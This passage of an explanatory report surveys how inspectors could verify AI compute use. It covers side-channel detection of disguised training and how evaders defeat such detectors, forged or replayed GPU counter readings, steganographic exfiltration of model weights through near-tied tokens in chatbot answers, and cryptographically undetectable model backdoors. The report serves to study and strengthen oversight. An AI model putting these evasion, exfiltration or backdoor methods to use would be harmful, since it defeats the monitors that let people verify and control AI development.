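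The last two columns represent two things that might happen between a violation and a re-screening. Inspectors might improve their software without discovering the particular trick (fourth column), or learn of the trick from a defector, a leaked document or their own experiments and add examples of it (last column).

All five rounds of tests were part of one project, with no gap of years between them, and the new detectors are the same kind of software as the old ones, with more examples and some extra summary figures. The experiment may therefore understate how much several years of progress could improve detection. It cannot show how fast that progress would come, or whether disguises would have improved as much over the same period if the evader had expected the data to be checked again.

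### A faster recording of the current

Counters that are read once a second miss brief events. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the cables that supply one NVIDIA H200 GPU and measured changes in the current about ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work, using 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their detector, also a random forest, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

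They then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise, and compared two detectors on them. One detector had only examples of ordinary work. The other also had examples of three of the disguises, and they tested it on the fourth. The ranges below are 95% intervals across the 17 models.

| Family of disguise | Detector fitted to ordinary work | Detector also fitted to the other three disguises |
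|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the weight update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the GPU down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training into inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing in training that changes only a few weights | 30–74% | 48–88% |

Having examples of some disguises clearly helped the detector catch others, but the last family of disguises remained difficult. When the detector also had examples of that family, and only the language model was new to it, the detection rate rose to 86–100%. New disguises were therefore harder for the detector than new language models.

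Gargiulo and Kulp next added a rule that looks for the short dip in current during a weight update. The forest had missed many of these dips because the update took up only a tiny part of the five seconds it summarised. With the rule, detection of the hardest family rose from 48–88% to 98–100%. Even the detector given no examples of any disguise improved from 30–74% to 90–100%.

Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the training that the first program had missed by applying a new rule, which looks for the dip, to recordings they already had. A later inspector with a stored recording would be doing much the same. But they wrote the rule after finding out which disguise worked best, and they have not tested it against an evader who knows about the dip. They also set its threshold so that it would add no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so the lack of extra alarms there is only weak evidence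 that it would add none on other recordings.

The rule also depends on how much detail the recording contains. The dip lasts a small fraction of a second, so counters read once a second would mostly miss it. A data centre might not have to keep ten million readings a second, however. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256, accuracy on ordinary work fell from 97% to 95%. They did not report the same test for disguised work, where the fine detail probably matters more.

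The four disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the same model, on the models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the loss. At a 69% reduction, a one-month run takes more than three months, which lowers the expected gain from cheating and leaves more records for inspectors to sample.

### Describing the permitted work

Both detectors need examples of training, and they do worst on disguises missing from those examples. An alternative, which Scher and Thiergart had discussed, is to record the permitted work and flag anything that differs from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a similar probe. The prover declares what the GPU does, the verifier makes a reference recording of that work, and the software learns what the declared work looks like without examples of training.

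Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current measurements while the GPU ran a small language model (168 million weights) or did other work. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training under any of five families of disguise. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor over a day of recordings, with short episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference. It detected all 188 complete episodes, typically within three seconds.

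The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for about 8.35 of those hours. The remaining time, less than half an hour, was all decode inference and produced no alarms. With so little data, the true rate during decode could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 150 a day for a single GPU. The monitor also separated the hardest disguise from permitted work by only a thin margin. The least suspicious window of that hidden run had an anomaly score of 0.658, and the alarm threshold was 0.629.

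An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Cryptographic or scientific calculations would also set it off. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the GPU was busy with non-AI work. A verifier would therefore have to investigate before accusing anyone of training a model.

#### Faulty and corrupt references

The method depends heavily on the reference. Kimpson's software uses one part of it to learn what permitted work looks like and a separate part to set the alarm threshold. When both parts contained decode but not idling, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because the verifier can tell something is wrong.

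Silent failures are more dangerous. When Kimpson left idling out of the first part but included it in the second, the software treated idling as unusual and raised the threshold until idling no longer caused alarms. The threshold was then too high for training to cross, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also gave no false alarms, so it would have looked to a verifier like an excellent monitor at an honest site. An honest operator can cause this failure by mistake.

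A prover could also corrupt the reference on purpose by training a model while the verifier is recording. If the training enters the first part of the reference, the software learns to treat it as normal. If the training enters the second part, it raises the threshold. Kimpson's software missed the hardest hidden run completely when training made up only a few per cent of the second part. Whichever part was corrupted, the software raised no alarms during permitted work.

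Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with known training. Such a test exposed the silent failure caused by idling, since the faulty monitor flagged 0.17% of undisguised training and a sound one flagged all of it. It did not expose the deliberate corruption of the threshold, because the corrupted monitor still flagged over 99% of undisguised training while missing the hidden run. The training used in a good test must therefore resemble the permitted work as closely as a real evasion would.

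For re-screening, the verifier would have to keep the reference as well as the recordings, because inspectors in 2029 could not simply compare measurements from 2026 with a new reference. In a rough check by Kimpson, references made from about four minutes of decode on one day flagged on average 29% of the decode recorded on other days. A reference that covered several days worked much better. If the prover trained a model while the original reference was being recorded, newer software that compared later work with that reference would have the same fault. The inspectors' best chance would be to examine the reference itself for training, which would require another kind of detector.

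### False alarms from newer software

Kimpson considered using Gargiulo and Kulp's detector for that purpose and found a serious drawback. He rebuilt their two detectors from their published recordings, one built without disguised examples and one with them. He then ran both on his own recordings, which included three runs of training alongside permitted inference.

| Kimpson's recordings | Flagged by the detector without disguised examples | Flagged by the detector with disguised examples |
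|---|---|---|
| Hidden run that was hardest to detect | 0% | 100% |
| The two other hidden runs | 100% | 100% |
| Permitted decode | 0% | 0% |
| Permitted prefill | 2.4% | 100% |

The newer detector caught the run that the older one had missed, but it also classified every window of permitted prefill as training. An inspector who counted only the violations found would consider the update a success. Differences in equipment may explain some of the errors, because Kimpson's versions were 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, compared with their own 97%. Inspectors who applied new software to old records from another site would face the same problem.

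Repeated screening also gives each permitted recording more chances to set off a false alarm. If inspectors ran five successive detectors over the same archive, each with Rahman and Tajdari's false alarm rate of 3.06%, and the detectors' mistakes were independent, about 14% of permitted recordings would set off at least one alarm. The mistakes would probably overlap in practice, which would lower the figure. Even so, an alarm from a new detector is better treated as a reason to demand the underlying data and replay the job than as proof of a violation. Both parties could also set aside old recordings that they agree are permitted and test each new detector on those first.

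### Whether the evader knows the detector

In their fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader full knowledge of the round 4 detector. Some of the resulting disguises escaped it up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the software.

The LessWrong post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* argues that under a treaty, an evader would normally have access to the detector. Two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector, so the evader would receive it as a condition of the agreement and would not need to steal it. Cankaya's draft supports this view, since it considers having both parties sign the screening code before anybody runs it. Rahman and Tajdari's description better fits a cloud company, which can keep its software secret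 from customers.

The post proposes making the detector public, keeping the measurement schedule and choice of samples secret, and relying on physical signs of training that are hard to suppress. A secret schedule prevents an evader from timing good behavior to the measurements. It does much less against a disguise that runs all the time, because the disguise will pass the known detector whenever the measurement takes place.

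Physical signs are more promising, judging by the work of Kimpson and colleagues, who assume that the operator knows the detector, its settings and its threshold. Their detector looks for the rhythm of training in the power supply of a whole data centre and tracks that rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, using a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. They tested eight families of disguise at different strengths. The most effective one hid the training in 73% of five-minute windows, but they caught 87% of such runs by combining evidence from a full day, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small-scale experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

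These figures come from simulated power readings that use the researchers' own model of inference. The researchers also chose the disguises themselves and did not search exhaustively for the best one. They did not simulate a battery large enough to smooth out the power draw, which could hide the rhythm from the meter. Their result does show that someone who knows how the detector works may still be unable to evade it without a large sacrifice. Nearly all the runs that went undetected for the day would have escaped the same test however long it continued, so catching them would take a different test.

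The dispute is mostly about screening at the time of the workload. It matters less for re-screening, because the prover must choose a disguise before the later detector exists.

In the fifth round, the round 4 detector caught as little as 6% of the training under disguises designed to exploit it. A newer detector, fitted to other disguises of the same type, caught between 43% and 87%. Replacing the detector removed most of the evader's advantage, though the newer one still missed the best disguise more than half the time.

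But that evader was trying to beat one known detector. An evader who expected re-screening could instead build a range of detectors that inspectors might develop, and use only a disguise that passed them all. None of the three studies tested this. Kimpson's evaders did not adapt to the detector, and Gargiulo and Kulp used four fixed disguises. Rahman and Tajdari call for more rounds with an informed evader, to learn whether detectors become more robust in general or whether an evader who knows the detector can always avoid detection.

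Preparing for unknown detectors would probably cost more than evading a known one, because the evader has to remove signs of training that no current software checks for. The extra cost might deter a company that wants to profit from the model. According to the LessWrong post, it probably wouldn't stop an actor preparing for catastrophic misuse, who may be willing to pay and wait.

### Forged readings

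All of these comparisons depend on the recording being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the evader cannot change the counters or feed invented readings to the monitor, and they stress that today's software cannot guarantee either. On current GPUs, software under the operator's control reads the counters. It could invent readings, or replay readings from an approved job while the GPU trains a model. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that no improvement to the classifier would let it detect such false readings.

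Re-screening does not help either, because if the file contains real readings from an earlier inference job, software from 2029 will correctly identify them as inference. A commitment would only show that the prover had not changed the false file since committing to it. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a research funding page on Manifund, describes a planned follow-up to Rahman and Tajdari's project that is motivated by this weakness and would use sensors outside the GPU.

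Rahman and Tajdari list three protections the counters would need: a way to read them that the operator cannot tamper with, a signature made with a key built into the hardware, and a start-up check that the monitoring software is the agreed version. A probe owned by the verifier avoids some of these problems, but inspectors would need physical access to the hardware and would probably have to guard the probe continuously.

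Inspectors who review the counters later could also compare them with a separate measurement that the prover could not forge. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version of this with a power meter between a desktop computer and the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its GPU reported. Under four of the disguises, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because they put a heavy load on the computer's main processor. The GPU's counters did not record that activity.

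## Hidden messages in AI outputs and the limits of later detection

A prover that secretly trains a model still has to get the results out of the data centre. If taps hash everything on the cables, the prover could try steganography, which here means hiding the results in innocent-looking data such as a chatbot's answers. A thief who broke into a company's servers could steal a model's weights the same way. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hidden data in AI outputs is by far the largest outgoing leak their design leaves open. The answers stay in the stored record, so inspectors could search them again years later. How much they would find depends on what else the prover recorded at the time.

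### Why there is room for a message

At each step, a language model gives every token a probability, and the software picks one partly at random. Several words could reasonably follow "The weather today is", so someone who reads the answer later can't tell whether the word was picked at random or deliberately.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, start from the known result that an output can carry no more hidden bits than its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A choice between two equally likely tokens can carry one bit, and a token that was certain to appear carries none. If a server may send any of about 150,000 tokens, each one can carry up to about 17 bits.

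The seed, the starting value of the random number generator, determines all these picks. A verifier that has the seed can replay the answer and work out which token the server should have sent at each step. If the server and the verifier did exactly the same arithmetic, this would leave no room for a hidden message. But rounding differences slightly change the probabilities, and when two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one is picked. A verifier that accepts these mismatches also has to accept deliberate ones that look the same.

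To see how often this happens, Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the answers, the same token always came next, and at nearly all the others, two different tokens appeared. When they ran an open model on hardware they controlled, only one token appeared at 99.8% of points.

### Replay with a fixed seed

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, used seeds to check whether a company runs the model it advertises. Over 98% of tokens matched on replay, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a cheaper version with heavily rounded weights. A simpler test, which used the text's average probability but not the seed, fell to near chance once the researchers adjusted the cheaper model to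 restore that average, while the seed-based test still worked.

Replay was less sensitive when the verifier had to accept answers from different types of chip. For one of the three models, the basic seed-based score then no longer reliably detected the smallest changes.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations, which exposed the cheaper version within two tokens. But these fingerprints can't replace the seed, because a provider could write any text it liked, run it through the right model afterwards and produce matching fingerprints.

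Rinberg and colleagues applied seeded replay to the theft of model weights. In their scheme, a company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate server replays a random selection. For each token, the server estimates how likely an uncompromised computer was to send it, given the seed, and flags tokens that are too unlikely. The researchers then counted how many different tokens would have passed at each position in the answer. This gives an upper limit on how much data a thief could hide, whatever the method.

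For a model with 30 billion weights, the limit on hidden data was below 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with false alarms on about 0.01% of honest tokens. A thief who could otherwise smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a day would then need more than 200 days. But the theoretical maximum of 17 bits per token applies only if the thief can send gibberish. Readable text carries much less hidden data, so a thief who was already sending readable text would be slowed by a factor of less than 200.

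### What a large data centre could leak

Cankaya and colleagues call their combination of tap and warden the Secure Gateway Device. To estimate what could still get past it, they take 0.5% of 17 bits, or roughly 0.1 bits per token, and apply it to 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so it could leave the data centre in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the prover controls every answer. The time is shorter than 200 days because this data centre sends out far more text than the terabyte a day that Rinberg and colleagues assumed.

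The table shows how the leak shrinks as replay leaves fewer tokens open. The second row and the leak rate in the last row come from Cankaya and colleagues. The other figures are illustrative calculations for the same data centre.

| What the verifier accepts | Hidden bits per token | Leak from the whole data centre | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 17 | 6.8 billion bits per second | 20 minutes |
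| Tokens that pass the 2025 replay test | 0.1 | 40 million bits per second | 2.3 days |
| Two choices at 2% of tokens | 0.02 | 8 million bits per second | 12 days |
| Two choices at 0.2% of tokens | 0.002 | 800,000 bits per second | 116 days |
| Only the exact token, leaving faked hardware failures | 0 | About 1,000 bits per day | Over 20 million years |

The 2% in the third row is a simplified estimate by Rinberg and colleagues. They can prove a limit of about that size only if the recipient doesn't have the seed and the server can't search through many possible answers for a convenient one.

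Even the last row's rate of 1,000 bits a day is enough to leak a small secret, such as a 256-bit encryption key, which could get out in about six hours. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to decrypt them.

Because later detection can't bring stolen weights back, the limit on speed has to work at the time.

### Exact replay of an old record

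The figure of 0.1 bits arises because the verifier cannot replay answers exactly, but replay could improve after the data centre has stored its records. Inspectors who learned to replay exactly could then recheck old answers. Mismatches they once had to allow would show that somebody had interfered with the answer, though the inspectors might not be able to read the hidden message.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that reproducing results exactly is realistic for inference. Repeated runs with the same chip type, software, number format, chip arrangement and batch size nearly always gave results identical down to the last bit. The exceptions came from routines that add numbers in whatever order the chip's processors finish. Cankaya found these only in software for some models with compressed weights.

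Old records can also be hard to check because the chips that produced them may no longer be available. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its system for repeatable inference gave identical results on two machines with the same type of NVIDIA chip, but no matches between two different types. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on ordinary processors. In one test, it exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values from part of a small language model. He estimates that checking 3,200 answers a day from a much larger model would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many to imitate the rounding as well.

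The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Cankaya expects that extending the program to them would need no new kinds of arithmetic. Training is harder to cover because it more often uses routines that add numbers in a varying order.

Repeating a run exactly also takes care. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs on a GPU gave different tokens from the first run, although the model and input were the same. The paper's alternative is a cryptographic proof of a simplified calculation, but this took 13.9 hours for a single inference with a 70-billion-weight model.

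Exact replay exposes a hidden message only in the answers that inspectors replay, so the chance of detection still depends on the sample.

### A newer detector for the same kind of record

Better statistics can also help while replay remains inexact. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a detector that considers how close the leading tokens were at each mismatch. Rounding can easily explain a mismatch when the top two tokens were nearly tied, but not when one was far ahead. The detector adds up this evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long it runs, provided that honest traffic continues to behave as it did during calibration.

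They tested the detector on four models, with simulated streams of 250 answers each. When the attacker didn't know the seeds, it caught every stream that carried a hidden message, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The rule Rinberg and colleagues published a year earlier caught none of these streams and raised a false alarm on every honest one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older rule. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to raise the alarm at the first token the rule labelled "dangerous". Even if only 0.01% of tokens cause false alarms, a 500-token answer with no hidden message has about a 5% chance of triggering one, and a long stream almost certainly will. The older rule labelled many of the attacker's tokens only "suspicious", which did not raise the alarm, and the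 newer software made better use of this existing evidence.

An attacker who knew the seeds could imitate honest rounding more closely. For one model, the detector caught every such stream at 0.026 bits per token. For another, whose honest answers varied more, it caught none even at 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, the data centre in the table could send out a terabyte in about eight days. That would take far more than 250 answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would catch a longer stream.

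To use this detector on old records, inspectors would need honest answers from the original system to calibrate it, much as Kimpson's monitor needs its original reference.

### Disguises that match honest output exactly

Suppose a log lists a thousand tosses of a fair coin, and someone has replaced them with a coded message whose heads and tails are just as random. No statistician could detect the message from the list alone, now or decades from now.

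Cachin gave this idea a precise form in 1998. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states the definition, let *C* be the probability distribution of honest texts and *S* that of texts with hidden messages. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

D(*C*, *S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log [*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)]

The sum runs over every possible text *x*. A method of hiding messages is ε-secure if the divergence is less than ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Under perfect security, every text is exactly as likely with a hidden message as without one, so any test that reads only the text has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate.

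A near-perfect disguise is much weaker than a perfect one if the verifier keeps many records. By a standard inequality, the detection rate for *n* independent texts can exceed the false alarm rate by at most √(*n*ε/2), where ε is the divergence per text, measured using natural logarithms. With a perfect disguise, ε is zero and extra texts never help the verifier. If ε is 0.000002, the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points for one text and 10 points for 10,000 texts. For a million texts, the inequality no longer rules out detection with certainty.

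At least for simple sources, messages can be hidden without changing the probability distribution of the output. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes ways to do this for sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The amount of hidden information can approach the entropy of the source. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives the same limit under Cachin's definition of steganographic security, so a source with only one possible output cannot carry a hidden message.

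If the log of coin tosses came with a seed that determined every toss, a verifier could regenerate the tosses and detect the replacement with one comparison. Similarly, a chatbot's answer may look ordinary, but running the model correctly with the seed and the right settings could produce only one answer, so a verifier can check whether the two match. Without the seed, a verifier can only judge whether the answer is plausible, so it can't detect a perfectly disguised message.

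### Hidden behaviour in models

Inspectors may also want to re-examine a stored model for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

One method can put a backdoor into any model by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Testers who can only send inputs and observe outputs have no practical way to find the backdoor, because finding an input that triggers it would amount to forging a signature.

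Another method defeats even testers who have the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that procedure uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for certain simple learning methods, but their proof doesn't show that it is possible for a modern chatbot.

Stored traffic gives inspectors an advantage over these testers. Once somebody uses a backdoor, the triggering input is in the record, so inspectors don't have to guess it. They still have to recognise that the model's response was wrong, which a replay can't show.

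### Which disguises could later software expose?

What could expose a disguise later depends on why inspectors miss it today.

| Why inspectors miss the disguise today | Example | What could expose it later |
|---|---|---|
| Their software overlooks evidence in the record | Hidden messages that passed the 2025 rule | Better software or more exact replay |
| A cryptographic assumption protects it | A backdoor based on digital signatures | An advance that breaks the cryptography |
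| The record contains no trace | A perfectly disguised message in an answer stored without its seed | Only outside evidence, such as a defector's testimony |

Cryptography can also protect hidden messages from detection. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, which shows that if basic cryptography works, then for any practical test, some method of hiding messages can beat it. A message hidden this way may still leave a trace, but no practical program can use that trace until somebody breaks the cryptography. Keeping the record therefore leaves the evader at some risk of later detection, though the same advance might weaken the hashes that protect the record.

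A clean result from re-screening looks the same in all these cases, so inspectors can't tell whether to wait for better software or give up on the record.

### What has to be right at capture

For hidden messages, the parties have to settle several things while the data centre is running:

- **Complete logs.** Replaying a log reveals nothing about an answer that never entered it, or that differed from what the server really sent, which is why the taps hash the traffic itself.
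- **Trusted seeds.** A prover that can choose the seeds, or retry until it gets an answer it wants, can steer its answers and still pass an exact replay. Rinberg and colleagues warn that their guarantees "degrade sharply" in that case. The seeds could come from the same kind of joint random draw that the warden uses for packet headers.
- **The settings of each run.** An inspector might be able to guess a missing software version, but would struggle to reconstruct the batch size of each forward pass.
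- **Timing and packet headers.** The hashes cover only the contents of the packets, so no later check can find a message that the warden failed to remove from their timing, order or headers.

The choice of software also determines which traces appear in the output. Batch size usually affects rounding, so an exact replay can reveal that the chips were processing undeclared requests alongside the declared ones. In earlier experiments, described in *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance*, Cankaya found that some settings leave no such trace. DeepSeek's V4 software gives the same result for any batch size, which makes replay easier but removes this evidence from the output. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding reveals whatever the rules restrict.

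Messages hidden in users' prompts remain an open problem. Replay can check a model's answer because the seed determines what that answer should have been. There is no such reference for a user's prompt, so replay can't show that a prompt carried secret instructions into the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a warden could reword incoming prompts while keeping their meaning, but this might make the answers worse, and they leave it to future research.

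## Company compute reports and the problem of defining a workload's purpose

Even a complete and genuine record of a job may not show what the job was for. This problem is central to a plan for AI companies to report how they divide their computing power between research, customers and other uses. Dean and Larsen (2026) set out the plan in November in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. A week earlier, Lifland (2026) had proposed such reports in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* as a first step towards "pacing", which means delaying when developers build AI of a given capability.

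### What companies would log and publish

Companies would log every job on their chips. Each entry would include the chip type, the time window and the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The other fields would depend on the type of job.

| Type of job | Who ran it | What it ran | Links to other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | The person responsible | Code and datasets | The jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
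| Inference for customers | The customer's account | Model, tokens and, where allowed, a transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Inference for the company itself | The internal account | Model, tokens and, where allowed, a transcript | Whether it feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The person responsible | Model, tokens and, where allowed, a transcript | The jobs it monitors |

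Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the company does not keep their prompts and answers. Entries for their jobs would have no transcript.

AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs by purpose, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't slowing down, 64% of computing goes to capabilities R&D (research that makes models more capable). Another 19% serves customers, 4% goes to other R&D, 4% runs classifiers that check for misuse, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but the company trains on the answers, so it counts towards capabilities, bringing that total to 66%.

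In a second example, the company has cut capabilities work to 20% and gives 51% to customers. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) by a year. They say they are not very confident in any given detail.

### Drawing the line around capabilities research

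Leicht (2026) objected in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means." Much in compute reports depends on what "capabilities" means.

Dean and Larsen classify computing as capabilities work if it has some positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Typical examples are experiments to improve algorithms, the generation or filtering of training data, the training of stronger models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They concede that the category is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with computing reported under another category.

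In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out criteria for a definition. Limiting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel their projects, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify a job. Simply counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these criteria, but a cap would then also restrict safety research and service to customers, so they look for a narrower definition.

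They would rather count a harmless job as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up progress, and they ignore jobs that need little computing. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping its exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development. They don't claim that it perfectly identifies which jobs will improve capabilities, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy.

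### What auditors would check

Lifland says auditors must check both that the company used its visible computing the way it claimed and that it has no computing they cannot see. Baker and colleagues similarly divide treaty verification into declared and undeclared uses.

Auditors would need to know the company well to assess the computing they can see. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes giving them the same access as privileged employees, and suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might even be enough if the penalties were harsh. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company, which makes the Claude models, allocates its computing, and announces that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators,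 according to its chief executive's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Dean and Larsen also propose that each report describe some non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. If mislabelled projects used 10% of that computing, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If they used 2%, the chance would be 45%. Somebody would still have to notice that the project's description was misleading.

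They want false reports to carry a penalty. Companies could first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial disclosures, where misreporting has more serious consequences. Executives and directors would then have a reason to check the numbers themselves.

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They project that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If that figure is a share of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than it reported. Six points is also more than the 4% that the company in the first example uses for all its non-capabilities R&D.

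Measuring an error rate also requires a right answer. Auditors can measure how far a company misstated its GPU-hours, but when experts disagree about whether a project advances capabilities, there is no true total of capabilities work to compare the report with. Two of the abuses that most worry Dean and Larsen, moving work to outside computers and misclassifying capabilities work, can happen without deliberate deception. A team that would lose its chips if its project counted as capabilities research has a strong incentive to describe the project as safety research, and may sincerely believe that it is.

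### Three jobs with more than one possible purpose

Suppose that in March a company's model writes 50,000 answers to programming questions for a paying customer, and the log lists the job as inference for customers. In September the company trains its next model on those answers. The March computation would have been identical if nobody had reused the answers, and an employee who filled in the "feeds into training" field in March may honestly have entered "no". An outside firm could also buy the answers, filter them and sell the best ones back to the company. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to train on customers' data and not to buy AI-generated data from outside.

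In April the company runs a model through 2,000 hacking tasks. The safety team wants to know whether the model is dangerous enough to need restrictions, while a research team wants to find its weaknesses and train them away. The tasks, answers and scores are the same for both, so one run may serve both teams. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the run counts as capabilities work if it has any effect on capabilities, so its classification may depend on who later uses the results. The log would link the run to any research job it launched automatically, but not to an experiment that a researcher started a week later after reading the scores.

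The last job involves reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The model produces these attempts, called rollouts, through ordinary inference. The weight update can take place on other chips, in which case a detector would find no sign of it on the chips that produce the rollouts. The same prompt repeated hundreds of times would be a clue, but safety testers and customers who want to choose the best of many answers also repeat prompts.

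A prover under a treaty could use this ambiguity to produce rollouts at a monitored site and train on them elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests recomputing outputs precisely enough to leave less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden data, which would stop developers from smuggling rollouts out. But this check would not catch a rollout sent openly as the answer to a supposed customer, because the recomputed output would match.

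### Rice's theorem and its limits

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on what automatic checking can do. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no checking program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can always tell whether another program will finish. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then prints a forbidden text. The second program prints the text only if P finishes, so a perfect checker for forbidden texts could also tell whether any given program finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

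This matters less for stored records than it might seem. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but an inspector has to check only one job, which ran for a known time on known inputs. The inspector can read the output to see whether the job printed a forbidden text. The theorem also allows a checker that makes occasional mistakes or refers difficult cases to a person.

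Purpose is harder to establish because it depends on what people intended and what they did with the results, so no checker can determine it from the job alone. Even an inspector who knew everything the program computed in the April run, including every intermediate number, couldn't tell whether it was a safety test, because a run for the research team would have produced the same numbers. The inspector would need other evidence, such as the message ordering the run or the experiment that used the scores. An inspector agent might be able to interpret such evidence, but only if somebody kept it.

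### When later events settle the purpose

Some of this evidence does not exist until later. In March, the company may not have decided yet whether to train on the 50,000 answers. Once they appear in the September training set, an inspector can establish that they contributed to capabilities work. Re-screening can therefore succeed even if the software has not improved, because inspectors have new facts to compare with the record.

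An inspector has to be able to connect the two records. The March answers, or at least their hashes, must still exist in September, so a company that deleted both after 30 days would leave nothing to match. The company must also keep the training set in a form that can be compared with individual answers. Hashing each answer separately would quickly find exact copies, but not trimmed or reformatted ones. Dean and Larsen's "trained on" category also includes answers that the company paraphrased first, and an inspector would need the text itself to find those.

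Dean and Larsen's log would narrow the search because it links each training job to its datasets. But if an outside firm bought the answers and resold them, the evidence would be split between two companies' records, and an auditor at one company would see only that company's part.

Finding a match is also much more informative than finding none. A distinctive answer in the training set is strong evidence that the company reused it. If the inspector finds no match, it may be that nobody reused the answers, or that somebody reworded them beyond recognition, trained on them at a hidden site, or stored them for future use. Later evidence can therefore move a job into the capabilities category but can rarely rule that category out permanently.

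### Rules that avoid judging purpose

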